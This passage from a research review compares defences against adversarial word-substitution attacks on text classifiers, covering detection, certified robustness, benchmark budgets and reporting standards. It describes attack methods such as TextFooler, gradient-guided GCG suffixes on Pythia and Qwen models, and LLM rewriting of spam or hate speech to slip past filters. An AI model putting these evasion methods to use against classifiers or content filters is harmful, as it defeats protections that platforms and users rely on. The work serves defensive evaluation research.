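With a false alarm rate of 10%, most flags would be wrong if attacks were rare. Suppose one text in 100 is an attack. Out of 10,000 texts, RTD-Guard would flag about 98 of the 100 attacked ones, but also 990 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but more attacks would get through.

The attacked texts came from an existing collection generated against BERT with no detector in place, so the attacks could not search for words that the detector would miss. Islam and colleagues' results indicate how much this can matter. Their system labelled 87.4% of AG News items correctly when TextFooler had prepared the texts against undefended RoBERTa, but 79.7% when TextFooler attacked the defended system itself. For Flooding-X, the figures were 66.8% and 49.5%.

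*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses AG News and IMDB, and covers TextBugger's character-level changes as well as TextFooler and PWWS.

### Penalising slope and curvature

The penalties in GBM and S-GBT come from a limit on how far a substitution can move the network's output. If a substitution shifts the input vectors by δ, *S-GBT* (June 2026) proves that the i-th output changes by no more than

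Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

M contains upper limits on the output's slopes, and T on its curvature. GBM training adds the entries of M to the loss as a penalty, and S-GBT training adds those of both M and T. The calculation depends on the network's design, and the published version covers only convolutional networks and LSTMs. The network must also be smooth, because a convolutional network built from the common ReLU units has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the penalty on T would do nothing.

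The tests allow up to eight possible replacements for each word, taken from its nearest neighbours in GloVe vectors. Under these rules, PWWS reduced the undefended LSTM's score on IMDB to 0.2%. With S-GBT, the LSTM still correctly classified 86.1% of the reviews it had classified correctly before the attack, and its clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%. The convolutional network's score of 80.3% under PWWS may be a misprint, because the stated gain of 5.7 points over GBM implies 82.0%.

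GBM and S-GBT both score highest under particle swarm, the most thorough of the three searches. *S-GBT* attributes its result to the curvature penalty, arguing that particle swarm exploits interactions between words. However, GBM has no such penalty and also scored about eight points higher under particle swarm than under PWWS. For each of the four older defences in the same comparison, scores under the two attacks differ by no more than two points. Particle swarm may have run with different settings against GBM and S-GBT than against the older defences.

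### Certified accuracy on IMDB

The inequality in *S-GBT* could in principle certify individual reviews by showing that the change from any permitted substitutions is too small to flip the predicted label. But the figures that *S-GBT* calls certified robust accuracy come from running attacks. Jia and colleagues' interval bounds from 2019 and SAFER from 2020 are still the main sources of IMDB figures based on proofs.

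Jia and colleagues certified an accuracy of 74.2% for a small convolutional network, assuming at most eight near-synonyms per word. A proof of this kind leaves attacks little room to lower accuracy. *S-GBT* reports that a convolutional network with interval training scored 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% under three quite different attacks, and an LSTM between 67.5% and 67.8%. Interval training lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy from 89.1% to 77.6%.

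SAFER's certified figure of 87.35%, for BERT, covers only the synonyms on its own lists. The proof does not trace numbers through the network, so it works for a classifier of any design. The argument rests on how many of the random copies an attacker can influence. SAFER draws a random replacement for each word from a list that belongs to that word. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym with nearly the same list, the random copies of the two texts are nearly the same too. Suppose the lists overlap by a share o and the attacker changes m words. The proportion of copies that can differ is then at most

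d = 1 − oᵐ

In the worst case, all of those copies switch from the winning label to the other one. The winning label loses d and the other gains d, so the prediction is safe if the winning label leads by more than 2d. With 20 changed words and an overlap of 99%, d is 18%, so a lead of more than 36 percentage points is enough. With an overlap of 95%, d is 64%, and no lead is large enough.

RanMASK's proof does not need the assumption about synonyms, and Li and colleagues name it as the only certified defence in their benchmark with this property. A copy in which every changed word is hidden looks the same before and after the attack, whatever the replacements were. The proof instead limits how many words can change. On a 44-word news item with 90% of the words hidden, four words remain visible in each copy. If the attacker changes six words, about 54% of the copies show none of them, so a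 unanimous prediction survives. With seven changed words the share falls to 49%, and the proof fails even for a unanimous prediction. The 2021 attack budget allowed thirteen changes on such an item, more than twice the six that RanMASK can certify at this setting.

The two certified figures for IMDB can't rank Jia and colleagues' method against SAFER, because they belong to different networks and different synonym lists.

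### Six datasets in place of two

Wang and Lin objected to the 2021 benchmark's two datasets, its single type of task and its lack of defences developed after 2020. They chose six other datasets. SST2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, and in SciTail it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

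They attacked whole test sets because a small sample may not represent the rest, although MR's test set, at 1,066 sentences, is barely larger than the usual sample. They used TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings. They included only defences that need no synonym list and work with any network design, which excluded DNE, ASCC and SAFER. That left three kinds of training in embedding space and four kinds of regularisation, to which they added TTSO++, their own version of TTSO. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on the four datasets without common-sense questions.

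| Defence | SST2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| TTSO | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

TTSO and TTSO++ are far ahead on the first three datasets and lose hardly any clean accuracy. On SciTail, where BERT kept 44.5% without a defence, even TTSO++ added only ten points. The results for RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the larger BGE-M3 follow much the same pattern. These scores don't show whether training at a high temperature removes errors or only hides them from the attack.

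TTSO++ is very close to TTSO. TTSO uses a temperature of 10, and TTSO++ adds half the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. With two classes, entropy cannot exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Gains of one to three points are surprisingly large for so small a change, and differences between training runs could explain some of them.

Without a defence, attacks did less damage on the common-sense questions. TextFooler cut RoBERTa's accuracy on SIQA from 71.2% to 58.0%, and TTSO++ raised accuracy under attack to 63.0%. On CSQA, TTSO++ raised it from 48.2% to 50.9%.

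FreeLB's weak results do not necessarily contradict those of FreeLB++, because Wang and Lin's version of FreeLB had the looser cap of FreeLB++ without its longer search. They capped the shift at 1, which in the 2021 experiments was the same as having no cap. But they allowed only five steps of 0.03 from a starting shift of 0.05, so the shift could never be longer than 0.2, and they did not test 30 steps.

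They also measured how much each defence slows training. PGD took four to ten times as long as ordinary training of RoBERTa, and FreeLB took two to three times as long. None of the regularisation methods added more than 30% to training time. A team that retrains its classifier every week might therefore choose label smoothing, if the modest gains in robustness were enough.

### Large language models under attack

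Wang and Lin left out large language models, mainly because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT even without an attack. Given instructions but no examples, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters classified 89.5% of SST2 sentences correctly, compared with BERT's 91.5%. On MRPC, Llama 3 scored 76.9% and BERT 84.4%. Their concern was reasonable, since low clean accuracy can make a model's attack success rate look better than it should. They also cited the cost of running such models, the difficulty of separating the model's performance from the effect of the prompt, and the fact that researchers in the field usually test smaller classifiers.

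The accuracy argument was already weak for some models. Wang and Lin's own comparison lists a 2023 result in which ChatGPT scored 98% on SST2 with five examples in the prompt, though the original test seems to have used very few sentences. The argument also depends on using the models without further training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 20,000 labelled examples per task, and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters reached at least 96.5% on IMDB.

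Howe and colleagues tested whether larger models are harder to attack, using ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. IMDB was one of their six classification tasks. Their attacks leave the review intact and add a short string of meaningless tokens to the end. The main attack, GCG, has full access to the model. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to find promising replacements, keeps the best single change, and repeats. The added tokens are unlikely to change whether a reader sees the review as positive or negative, and the researchers checked a sample of texts by hand.

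On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of the reviews that the smallest Pythia model had classified correctly, and on fewer than 20% for the largest. These are medians over at least three training runs. The largest model's clean accuracy was at least 95.5%, so it still classified at least 76% of all reviews correctly under attack. Howe and colleagues chose the attack strength for each task to avoid success rates of 0% or 100%, so the difference between the models is more informative than either rate.

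Larger models were not reliably more robust on other tasks. In spam detection, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Robustness differed less among the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their sizes span a narrower range, or because their training set was very large and much of it came from bigger models.

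Running GCG for more rounds takes more computation, and each increase raised its success rate, whether or not the model had a defence. Howe and colleagues then trained models on attacked texts. At every model size they studied, an attacker who doubled its computation gained more than a defender who doubled the computation spent on this training. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that the defender could gain the advantage with large enough models if the trend continues.

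These IMDB results are not comparable with TextFooler scores. GCG needs the model's gradients, and a gibberish filter might catch its suffixes. TextFooler needs only the model's output probabilities, but it has to keep the text readable. Howe and colleagues do cite one earlier study in which larger models were somewhat more robust to word substitutions.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no steady benefit from model size. It tested attacks on reward models, which score the quality of a text rather than label its topic or sentiment. Among three related models with one, three and eight billion parameters, the three-billion model was generally the most robust. Attacks that inserted a sentence succeeded more often as the models grew.

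Chat models usually reply with a label and no probabilities, which makes word-substitution attacks on them harder. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) gets around this by asking the model how confident it is and using the answer to guide word choice. One of the attacks it compares with this method needs no word list. It prompts the language model to replace words in the text with synonyms, checks whether the same model misclassifies the result, and tries up to twenty times.

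*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also uses language models as both attacker and target. In one setting GPT-4o rewrites texts to fool Llama 3 70B, and in another each model attacks itself. The tasks are detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Only texts from the harmful class are altered, since those are the ones someone would want to get past a filter.

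## Comparing defences tested under different attack budgets

Anyone choosing a defence has to compare scores from different papers, and those papers seldom give the attacker the same budget. BERT without any defence is a useful check on such comparisons, because it should score about the same everywhere if the tests are alike. Jin and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler in 2019, Li and colleagues in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues in 2022, when they tested their information-bottleneck defence. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, used TextFooler as a baseline for a new attack. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, used it to compare ways of training on attacked texts. Their results for undefended BERT on IMDB were as follows:

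| Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Candidates per word | Cap on changed words | Minimum sentence similarity | Query cap | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 90.9% | 13.6% | 50 | None stated | Not stated | None stated | 1,000 |
| Lv and colleagues | 90.9% | 11.2% | 50 | None stated | Not stated | None | 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 92.1% | 10.3% | 50 | 10% | 0.84 | 50 per word of text | 1,000 |
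| Zhang and colleagues | 91.5% | 0.8% | 50 (default) | 15% | 0.84 (default) | None (default) | 200 |
| Ivgi and Berant | 93.4% | 70.2% | 3.6 on average | 10% | 0.7 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

"Default" marks the settings of TextAttack's version of TextFooler, which Zhang and colleagues used and presumably did not change. Clean accuracy varies by less than three points, but accuracy under attack ranges from 0.8% to 70.2%. The best defence in Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++, scored 45.3% on IMDB under TextFooler. Undefended BERT scored 25 points higher in Ivgi and Berant's test.

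The spread is smaller on AG News:

| Source | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Candidates per word | Cap on changed words | Minimum sentence similarity | Query cap | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 94.2% | 12.5% | 50 | None stated | Not stated | None stated | 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 94.5% | 19.1% | 50 | 30% | 0.84 | 50 per word of text | 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 94.5% | 9.1% | 50 (default) | 15% | 0.84 (default) | None (default) | 1,000 |
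| Gupta and colleagues | About 95% | About 17% | 50 (default) | None (default) | 0.84 (default) | None | 1,000 |

The last row is converted from Gupta and colleagues' figure of 18.2%, which is a share of only the texts that BERT first classified correctly. That is about 17% of all texts if BERT's clean accuracy was near 95%. Islam and colleagues, who ran TextFooler through the OpenAttack library, measured 46.7% on AG News but only 8.8% on IMDB. Their test was about as hard as most others on IMDB but much easier on AG News, so checking a test on a single dataset isn't enough to correct for its leniency.

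### What explains the gaps

The 70.2% is the easiest result to explain. Ivgi and Berant's test differed mainly in which replacement words it allowed. They used a smaller synonym dictionary and rejected any replacement that changed the part of speech, lowered the similarity of the surrounding 15 words below 0.7, or made the text more than 25% less predictable to the language model GPT-2. Only 97 of the 242 words in an average review had a permitted replacement. The caps on changed words and queries cannot account for a gap of 60 points, because Ivgi and Berant capped changed words at 10%, as Li and colleagues did, and allowed 2,000 queries, more than TextFooler needed on average in any of the other tests.

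They chose these rules because TextFooler's replacements sometimes reversed the meaning, as when it changed "compelling" to "unconvincing" in a favourable sentence. To check that their programs worked, they also ran the attacks with TextFooler's larger dictionary, its looser filters and no caps, and the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The dictionary and the filters changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but the result agrees with what Morris and colleagues found when they tightened TextFooler's word threshold.

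The stricter rules kept the labels intact. Ivgi and Berant had graduate students label 50 IMDB reviews, both in their original form and as altered by the researchers' attack. The students were 98% accurate on the originals and 96% accurate on the altered versions. This suggests that most of the attack's successes in their test were real classifier errors. An attack with looser rules finds more errors, but it also counts as successes more texts whose meaning it has changed.

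The scores of 13.6%, 11.2% and 10.3% are close enough for sampling error to explain much of the difference. Two of them can still be usefully compared, because Lv and colleagues probably used the same released models and reviews as Jin and colleagues. Their clean accuracies on IMDB match to the decimal for all three networks that both groups attacked. Yet TextFooler changed 3.8% of the words and used 694 queries in Lv and colleagues' tests, compared with 6.1% and 1,134 in Jin and colleagues'. Lv and colleagues accepted candidate words with a similarity of 0.5, while Jin and colleagues state 0.7. A lower threshold would have this effect, since it gives the attack more damaging words early in the search. But Jin and colleagues' released program may also have used 0.5, in which case the cause is some other difference between the two programs.

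Zhang and colleagues' 0.8% is harder to explain. They attacked only 200 reviews, but even allowing for sampling error, the true figure is unlikely to exceed about 3%. They allowed 31 changed words in a 208-word review, where Li and colleagues allowed 20, which might explain part of the gap. On AG News, however, their cap was tighter, with six changes in a 44-word item instead of 13, and BERT still scored ten points lower, so something else must have made their test harder. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on IMDB and ten on AG News, while Ivgi and Berant trained for three on IMDB. Long training may produce a more fragile classifier, but the published results can't separate that effect from differences in the attack.

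The other attacks make a simple correction even less plausible. Zhang and colleagues' undefended BERT scored lower than Li and colleagues' on AG News under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but far higher under TextBugger:

| Undefended BERT on AG News | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 27.2% | 23.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.1% | 13.3% | 42.2% |

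If one classifier were simply weaker, it should have done worse under all three attacks. TextBugger averaged 175 queries in Zhang and colleagues' test and 321 in Li and colleagues', which suggests it had fewer candidates to try for each word in Zhang and colleagues' test. So one paper's tests can be stricter than another's for some attacks and more lenient for others.

### Why subtracting the baseline does not help

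A defence usually can't add the same number of points at every attack budget. Comparing gains instead of raw scores, where a gain is the defence's score minus the undefended score in the same paper, therefore doesn't usually correct for differences in budget.

For each text, let b* be the smallest query budget at which the attack succeeds. If the classifier errs before the attack, b* is zero, and if the attack never succeeds, b* is infinite. Accuracy under attack at budget b is then

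A(b) = share of texts with b* > b

and the gain from a defence is

G(b) = A_defended(b) − A_undefended(b)

At a budget of zero, a defence's gain in accuracy under attack is the difference in clean accuracy, which is normally close to zero. At a very large budget, it is the difference, with and without the defence, in the share of texts on which the attack never succeeds. In between, it depends on how many texts have a b* (the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds) above the budget with the defence and below it without. A defence that only raises the budget needed for each success has a large gain at medium budgets and almost none at large ones.

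In a hypothetical example, defence A increases the number of queries needed to attack nearly every text, while defence B protects some texts completely and does little for the rest.

| Queries allowed | No defence | Defence A | Gain from A | Defence B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 0 | 92% | −2 |
| 100 | 60% | 85% | 25 | 70% | 10 |
| 300 | 30% | 70% | 40 | 55% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 40% | 28 | 46% | 34 |
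| 3,000 | 8% | 18% | 10 | 42% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 4 | 40% | 34 |

Defence A is 15 points ahead of defence B at 300 queries but 30 points behind at 10,000. If one paper tests A with 300 queries and another tests B with 10,000, a reader who subtracts each paper's baseline finds a gain of 40 points for A and 34 for B, and concludes that A is better. But an attacker with 10,000 queries would break almost every text that A protects.

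Published results for PGD and FreeLB, which both train on shifted word vectors, show this kind of reversal. The table also includes the related method TA-VAT and InfoBERT, which trains the model to suppress noise in its word vectors. All scores are for AG News under TextFooler.

| Defence | Li and colleagues | Gain | Zhang and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | | 9.1% | |
| PGD | 24.8% | 5.7 | 59.0% | 49.9 |
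| FreeLB | 31.6% | 12.5 | 13.6% | 4.5 |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% | 11.9 | 56.7% | 47.6 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 12.7 | 65.0% | 55.9 |

FreeLB's gain was more than twice PGD's in 2021 but less than a tenth of PGD's in 2022. The attack budget is unlikely to be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues trained the older defences themselves, and Li and colleagues had shown that changing one training setting, the largest permitted shift, could move PGD's score by more than 20 points.

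The attacks may also have differed between models in Zhang and colleagues' results. On IMDB, DeepWordBug averaged more than 2,000 queries against PGD and TA-VAT but between 356 and 622 against every other model. FreeLB was in the lower group even though it resisted the attack better than PGD or TA-VAT. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2, DeepWordBug used about the same number of queries against every model. The simplest explanation is that the attack could try more misspellings per word against PGD and TA-VAT on IMDB, which would mean that scores in the same table were measured under different budgets.

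Zhang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on SST-2 because they attacked the same models with and without the 15% cap on changed words. The cap allows three changes in a 20-word sentence.

| Defence on SST-2, TextFooler | With cap | Gain | Without cap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | | 5.6% | |
| PGD | 27.9% | 2.6 | 6.7% | 1.1 |
| FreeLB | 29.5% | 4.2 | 8.1% | 2.5 |
| TA-VAT | 34.6% | 9.3 | 14.5% | 8.9 |
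| Information bottleneck | 37.6% | 12.3 | 21.1% | 15.5 |

The defences stayed in the same order here, so a change of budget does not always reverse a ranking. Gains over the baseline shrank for the three older methods and grew for the information bottleneck, but changes of two or three points could be due to chance. The ratio to the baseline is less stable than the difference from it. The information bottleneck scored 1.5 times the baseline with the cap and 3.8 times the baseline without it.

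### How scores change as the budget grows

Most of the direct evidence about query budgets comes from comparisons between attacks. Yoo and colleagues measured success at every query limit up to 20,000 on Yelp reviews and up to 3,000 on two short-text datasets, including MR, which contains one-sentence film reviews. On Yelp and MR, attacks that first rank the words did best at low limits. Plain greedy search and beam search, which try every permitted swap in the text before each change, overtook them as the limit rose.

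The query limit can determine which search method works better. For a 150-word review with five usable candidates for each word, an attack that ranks words uses 150 queries for the ranking and can make its first change after five more. Plain greedy search has to try 150 × 5 = 750 swaps before it changes anything, so it fails under a limit of 700 queries. With enough queries, it chooses better swaps because it reconsiders the whole text after each one. In Yoo and colleagues' tests against BERT on Yelp, with no query limit and replacements drawn from word vectors, plain greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts with 810 queries, while search ranked by word deletion succeeded on 33.7% with 189.

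The best attack also depended on the text. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one short sentence follows from another, ranking the words was not worth the queries it used, and other methods did better with few queries. Yoo and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose a search method to suit the query budget and the victim model. A defence paper that raises the query limit but keeps the same ranked attack therefore does not test what an attacker with more queries would do.

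Lv and colleagues' attack, BufferSearch, shows how much a low limit can matter. It works like TextFooler, but remembers how far each replacement lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, the program uses a statistical test to pick out the replacements that have done clearly more damage than the rest, and queries the classifier only on those. Without a query limit, the memory makes no visible difference to the damage done to undefended BERT on IMDB:

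| Attack on IMDB, no query limit | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 11.2% | 3.8% | 694 |
| BufferSearch | 11.7% | 4.2% | 502 |
| PWWS | 13.5% | 5.0% | 3,241 |

Lv and colleagues then repeated the tests with limits of 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 queries per review. At the low limits, BufferSearch fooled the classifier several times as often as the other two attacks, but the success rates converged as the limit rose. These attacks would rank very differently in a paper that allowed 300 queries than in one that allowed unlimited queries, where the gap between the first two is half a point. The limit does not quite measure how many queries BufferSearch needs per review, because each of its attacks benefits from queries made during earlier ones.

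The same effect can make an undefended classifier look robust. At the success rates that Guo and colleagues measured for TextFooler on AG News, undefended BERT with a clean accuracy of about 94% would keep roughly 60% accuracy with a limit of 200 queries and 41% with a limit of 300. A paper with the 200-query limit could therefore report a higher score for undefended BERT than the 51.5% that FreeLB++ kept in the 2021 benchmark, where the attack could make up to 2,200 queries on an average item.

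Ivgi and Berant studied query budgets above 2,000. They had designed an attack, BFF, that avoids the main weakness of greedy search, which is that it can't return to an earlier version of the text when a line of changes stops helping. BFF keeps every altered text it has tried and always continues from the one with the lowest classifier confidence in the correct label. To reduce the number of queries, it first estimates which position to change and then searches for a replacement word. On an average IMDB review, this takes about 100 queries per step, compared with about 350 to test every combination.

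When allowed more than 2,000 queries, BFF and the genetic attack fooled the classifier more often, especially on IMDB, which has more permitted rewordings to search. TextFooler and random sampling levelled off. Each increase in the limit helped less than the one before, and the ranking of the attacks did not change. Ivgi and Berant conclude that 2,000 queries are enough to compare attacks and to judge how much a training method improves robustness.

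Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. All the curves are for models without a defence, so they can't show whether two defences would swap ranks above 2,000 queries. The order of the attacks also changed at lower query limits, where TextFooler and random sampling started well and then fell behind. This fits Yoo and colleagues' results. The ranking seems unstable while some attacks are still completing their first steps, and seems to settle once they have enough queries to use their search methods.

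An equal query limit still isn't enough to show which defence is better. Ivgi and Berant trained BERT in several ways and attacked each model on IMDB with up to 2,000 queries. In the table, "once" means they generated the altered texts before training, and "continually" means they generated new ones against the current model at every training step.

| Altered texts used in training | Random sampling | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic attack |
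|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| From TextFooler, once | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| From random sampling, continually | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| From TextFooler, continually | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| From BFF, continually | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Training once on TextFooler's texts raised accuracy under TextFooler by seven points but lowered it under random sampling by five. Continual training with random sampling did better than continual training with TextFooler under the genetic attack, but worse under TextFooler. These gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error on 1,000 reviews, although Ivgi and Berant trained the slower methods only once on IMDB. Training on BFF's texts gave the best or equal best result under every attack, so in this test the choice of attack changed the ranking of the training methods only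 below first place.

They also counted a review as robust only if both TextFooler and BFF failed on it. By this measure, the undefended model's accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 49.9% under BFF alone.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026) used far larger budgets on models that score texts instead of assigning topics or sentiment. Its attack scores 256 candidate texts at each step and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 candidates in total. The study compares several forms of adversarial training and warns that robustness "can seem misleadingly strong under weaker budgets".

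In one of its examples, a BERT-based model had to find passages that answered a question about caffeine, and the attacker wanted it to rank an irrelevant passage about trees first. This took 40 word swaps guided by the model's gradients, 113 swaps suggested by a language model, or 407 simple edits such as swapped letters. A test that allowed 100 edits would have recorded one success and two failures on this passage. In another example, fooling a model that scores chatbot replies took 4,295 simple edits. If each step makes one edit, that attack would have failed under the study's own limit of 512 steps.

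Such large budgets make sense there because the attacker doesn't need to preserve the passage's meaning. On IMDB and AG News, thousands of edits would destroy the meaning of the review or news item, so only the query budget could be that large.

### When the defender knows the attacker's synonyms

Two tests can have identical limits and still differ in what the defender knows. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all rely on lists of synonyms, and earlier papers often gave the defence the same list as the attack. Li and colleagues gave the attacker synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender synonyms from ordinary GloVe vectors. They then repeated the AG News tests with a shared list:

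| Defence on AG News | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

BERT with no defence scored 19.1% under TextFooler, so SAFER's gain was 27.5 points with the attacker's word list and 12.7 without it. More than half of the 27.5-point gain depended on having that list. All three defences had slightly lower clean accuracy with the attacker's list, so their higher scores under attack don't come from being better classifiers in general.

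Giving the defence the attacker's synonym list also changes the ranking. Under TextFooler, RanMASK, which needs no synonyms, scored 37.9%. SAFER scored nearly nine points higher than RanMASK when it used the attacker's list and six points lower when it didn't. Under TextBugger, FreeLB++ beat SAFER by half a point when SAFER used the list and by almost 15 points when it didn't.

The separate lists partly overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A defender whose list overlapped less with the attacker's might have scored even lower. Protection depends most on the proportion of the attacker's synonyms that the defender has trained on, which these figures don't measure. If the defender's list is short, that proportion could be low even when most of the list also appears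 in the attacker's.

Li and colleagues recommend that future tests keep the attacker's synonyms from the defender, because nobody can dictate which words a real attacker uses. It is also fair to report the score with a shared list, since the usual lists are public and a sensible defender would train on them, but that score applies only to attacks using that list. An attacker can easily switch to another source of synonyms, and the drop from 46.6% to 31.8% indicates how the score may then change.

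The same issue affects Ivgi and Berant's comparison. Their training methods altered texts using the same dictionary and filters as the test attacks. FreeLB, which uses no word list, scored 62.5% on IMDB when both TextFooler and BFF attacked each review, compared with 78.9% for continual training with BFF. Some of that 16-point lead may come from the shared dictionary, and a test with a different one would show how much.

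### Whether to cap queries

Li et al. and Gupta et al. take opposite positions on query limits. Li et al. argue that genetic and similar searches succeed by making huge numbers of queries, and that almost no model can stay accurate under them. They call this "especially unfair to defenders" and conclude that a benchmark must restrict the attack before it can compare defences. They add that greedy attacks already succeed often enough to be a serious test.

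Gupta and colleagues note that a smaller query budget always makes a defence look better. Because the field had no established protocol, they set no limit, which they describe as "the most challenging conditions for the defense methods".

In practice, the two tests are more alike than the arguments suggest. Gupta and colleagues used TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, all greedy attacks that seldom come near Li and colleagues' query cap and so gain little from unlimited queries. Removing the cap makes a test harder only if the test also includes an attack that can use the extra queries, such as BFF, beam search or particle swarm. Gupta and colleagues' setup is therefore not the hardest test, although it does avoid rewarding a defence for exhausting a small query budget.

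The disagreement is about what the score should mean. If it is meant to approximate robust accuracy, the share of texts on which no permitted rewording fools the classifier, a cap can only make the estimate worse, because each additional successful attack brings the upper bound closer to the true value. If it is meant to predict what would happen to a service that charges for queries or blocks heavy users, a cap is necessary and should reflect the price or the blocking rule. Li and colleagues' cap reflects neither, because it grows with the length of the text and the number of candidates. A service would have no reason to allow 10,400 queries about a film review but only 2,200 about a news item.

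Their argument about fairness is also weaker than it looks. It is useful to learn that no defence survives a large budget, and a limit applied equally to every defence still favours those that do well at that limit. In the invented example, a cap of 300 queries strongly favours defence A and hides the main advantage of defence B. Their concern about computing time is more persuasive. At the rates Yoo and colleagues measured on Yelp reviews, attacking eleven defences with particle swarm on 1,000 long reviews each would take hundreds of millions of queries.

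### What a comparable result has to state

A name and a percentage, such as "45% under TextFooler", leave out most of what produced the score. To compare a new result with an older one, a reader needs the following:

- **The attack program.** Researchers should name the library and version, and list every setting they changed. For similarity, they should say which encoder they used, whether the threshold is a cosine or an angle, and whether it applies to the whole text or a window around each change.
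- **The limits per text.** These are the candidates per word, the share of words changed and the number of queries. An average of 15% changed words is a much looser limit than a maximum of 15%.
- **Both sources of synonyms.** A defence that uses synonyms should have one score with the attacker's list and one without it.
- **The undefended model under the same attack.** Its score can't correct for a different budget, but an unusual value such as 0.8% or 70.2% warns readers that the test differs from others. Its training time and the longest text it accepts may help explain why.
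- **The sample and the denominator.** The reader needs the number of texts, and whether the score covers all of them or only those that the model first classified correctly.
- **The spread between training runs.** On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant found standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.1 points over three runs, enough to matter when two defences are a few points apart.

Researchers should also rerun at least one strong older defence under the new budget, with settings tuned for robustness, instead of copying its published score, because a rerun can give a very different result. When Islam and colleagues reran FreeLB++ on IMDB, for example, they got a much lower score than the published one.

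Even if a report fully describes one budget, readers can't predict the score at another. A curve of accuracy against budget solves this, and for queries it can take little more computation than a single score. Researchers can run the attack once, at the highest query limit their computing resources allow, and record how many queries it needed to change each prediction. Suppose the classifier gets 60 of 1,000 texts wrong before the attack, and the attack succeeds on another 340 within 300 queries. Accuracy under attack at a limit of 300 is then 60%, and the same records give the score at any other limit up to the maximum.

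A single TextFooler run also shows how results vary with the cap on changed words, because a tighter cap only stops the same search earlier. Changing the candidate limit or similarity threshold can change the search itself, so each value needs a separate run. Attacks that plan their search around the number of queries available also need a separate run for each query budget.

If one defence's curve lies above another's at every limit by more than the margin of error, it is the better defence against that attack. If the curves cross, the paper can report the range of limits over which each defence does better. Plotting queries per word makes it easier to compare IMDB with AG News. If a curve is still falling at the highest limit, a larger budget would lower the score further. If it is flat there, the classifier may be robust on the remaining texts, or the attack may have tried every change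 its search allows, as TextFooler does. Testing with a search that can revise its earlier choices would help to distinguish these two explanations.

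## Defences that stop the attack's search without removing the errors

A score-based attack can also fail because the classifier's outputs no longer show which changes are working. TextFooler uses drops in confidence both to rank words and to choose replacements. Most attacks on a film review need several replacements, and the label stays the same until the last one, so falling confidence is the only sign of progress. If the outputs barely move, or move at random, the attack targets the wrong words, discards useful replacements and stops. Accuracy under attack then rises, even though the classifier makes the same errors as before and a rewording that it mislabels may be only a few replacements away.

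### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

SAFER and RanMASK, which classify many altered copies of each text, can combine the results in two ways. They can average the copies' scores, or they can count each copy's label as a vote and report the vote shares as probabilities. Li and colleagues tried both on AG News under TextFooler:

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, averaged scores | Accuracy under attack, votes |
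|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
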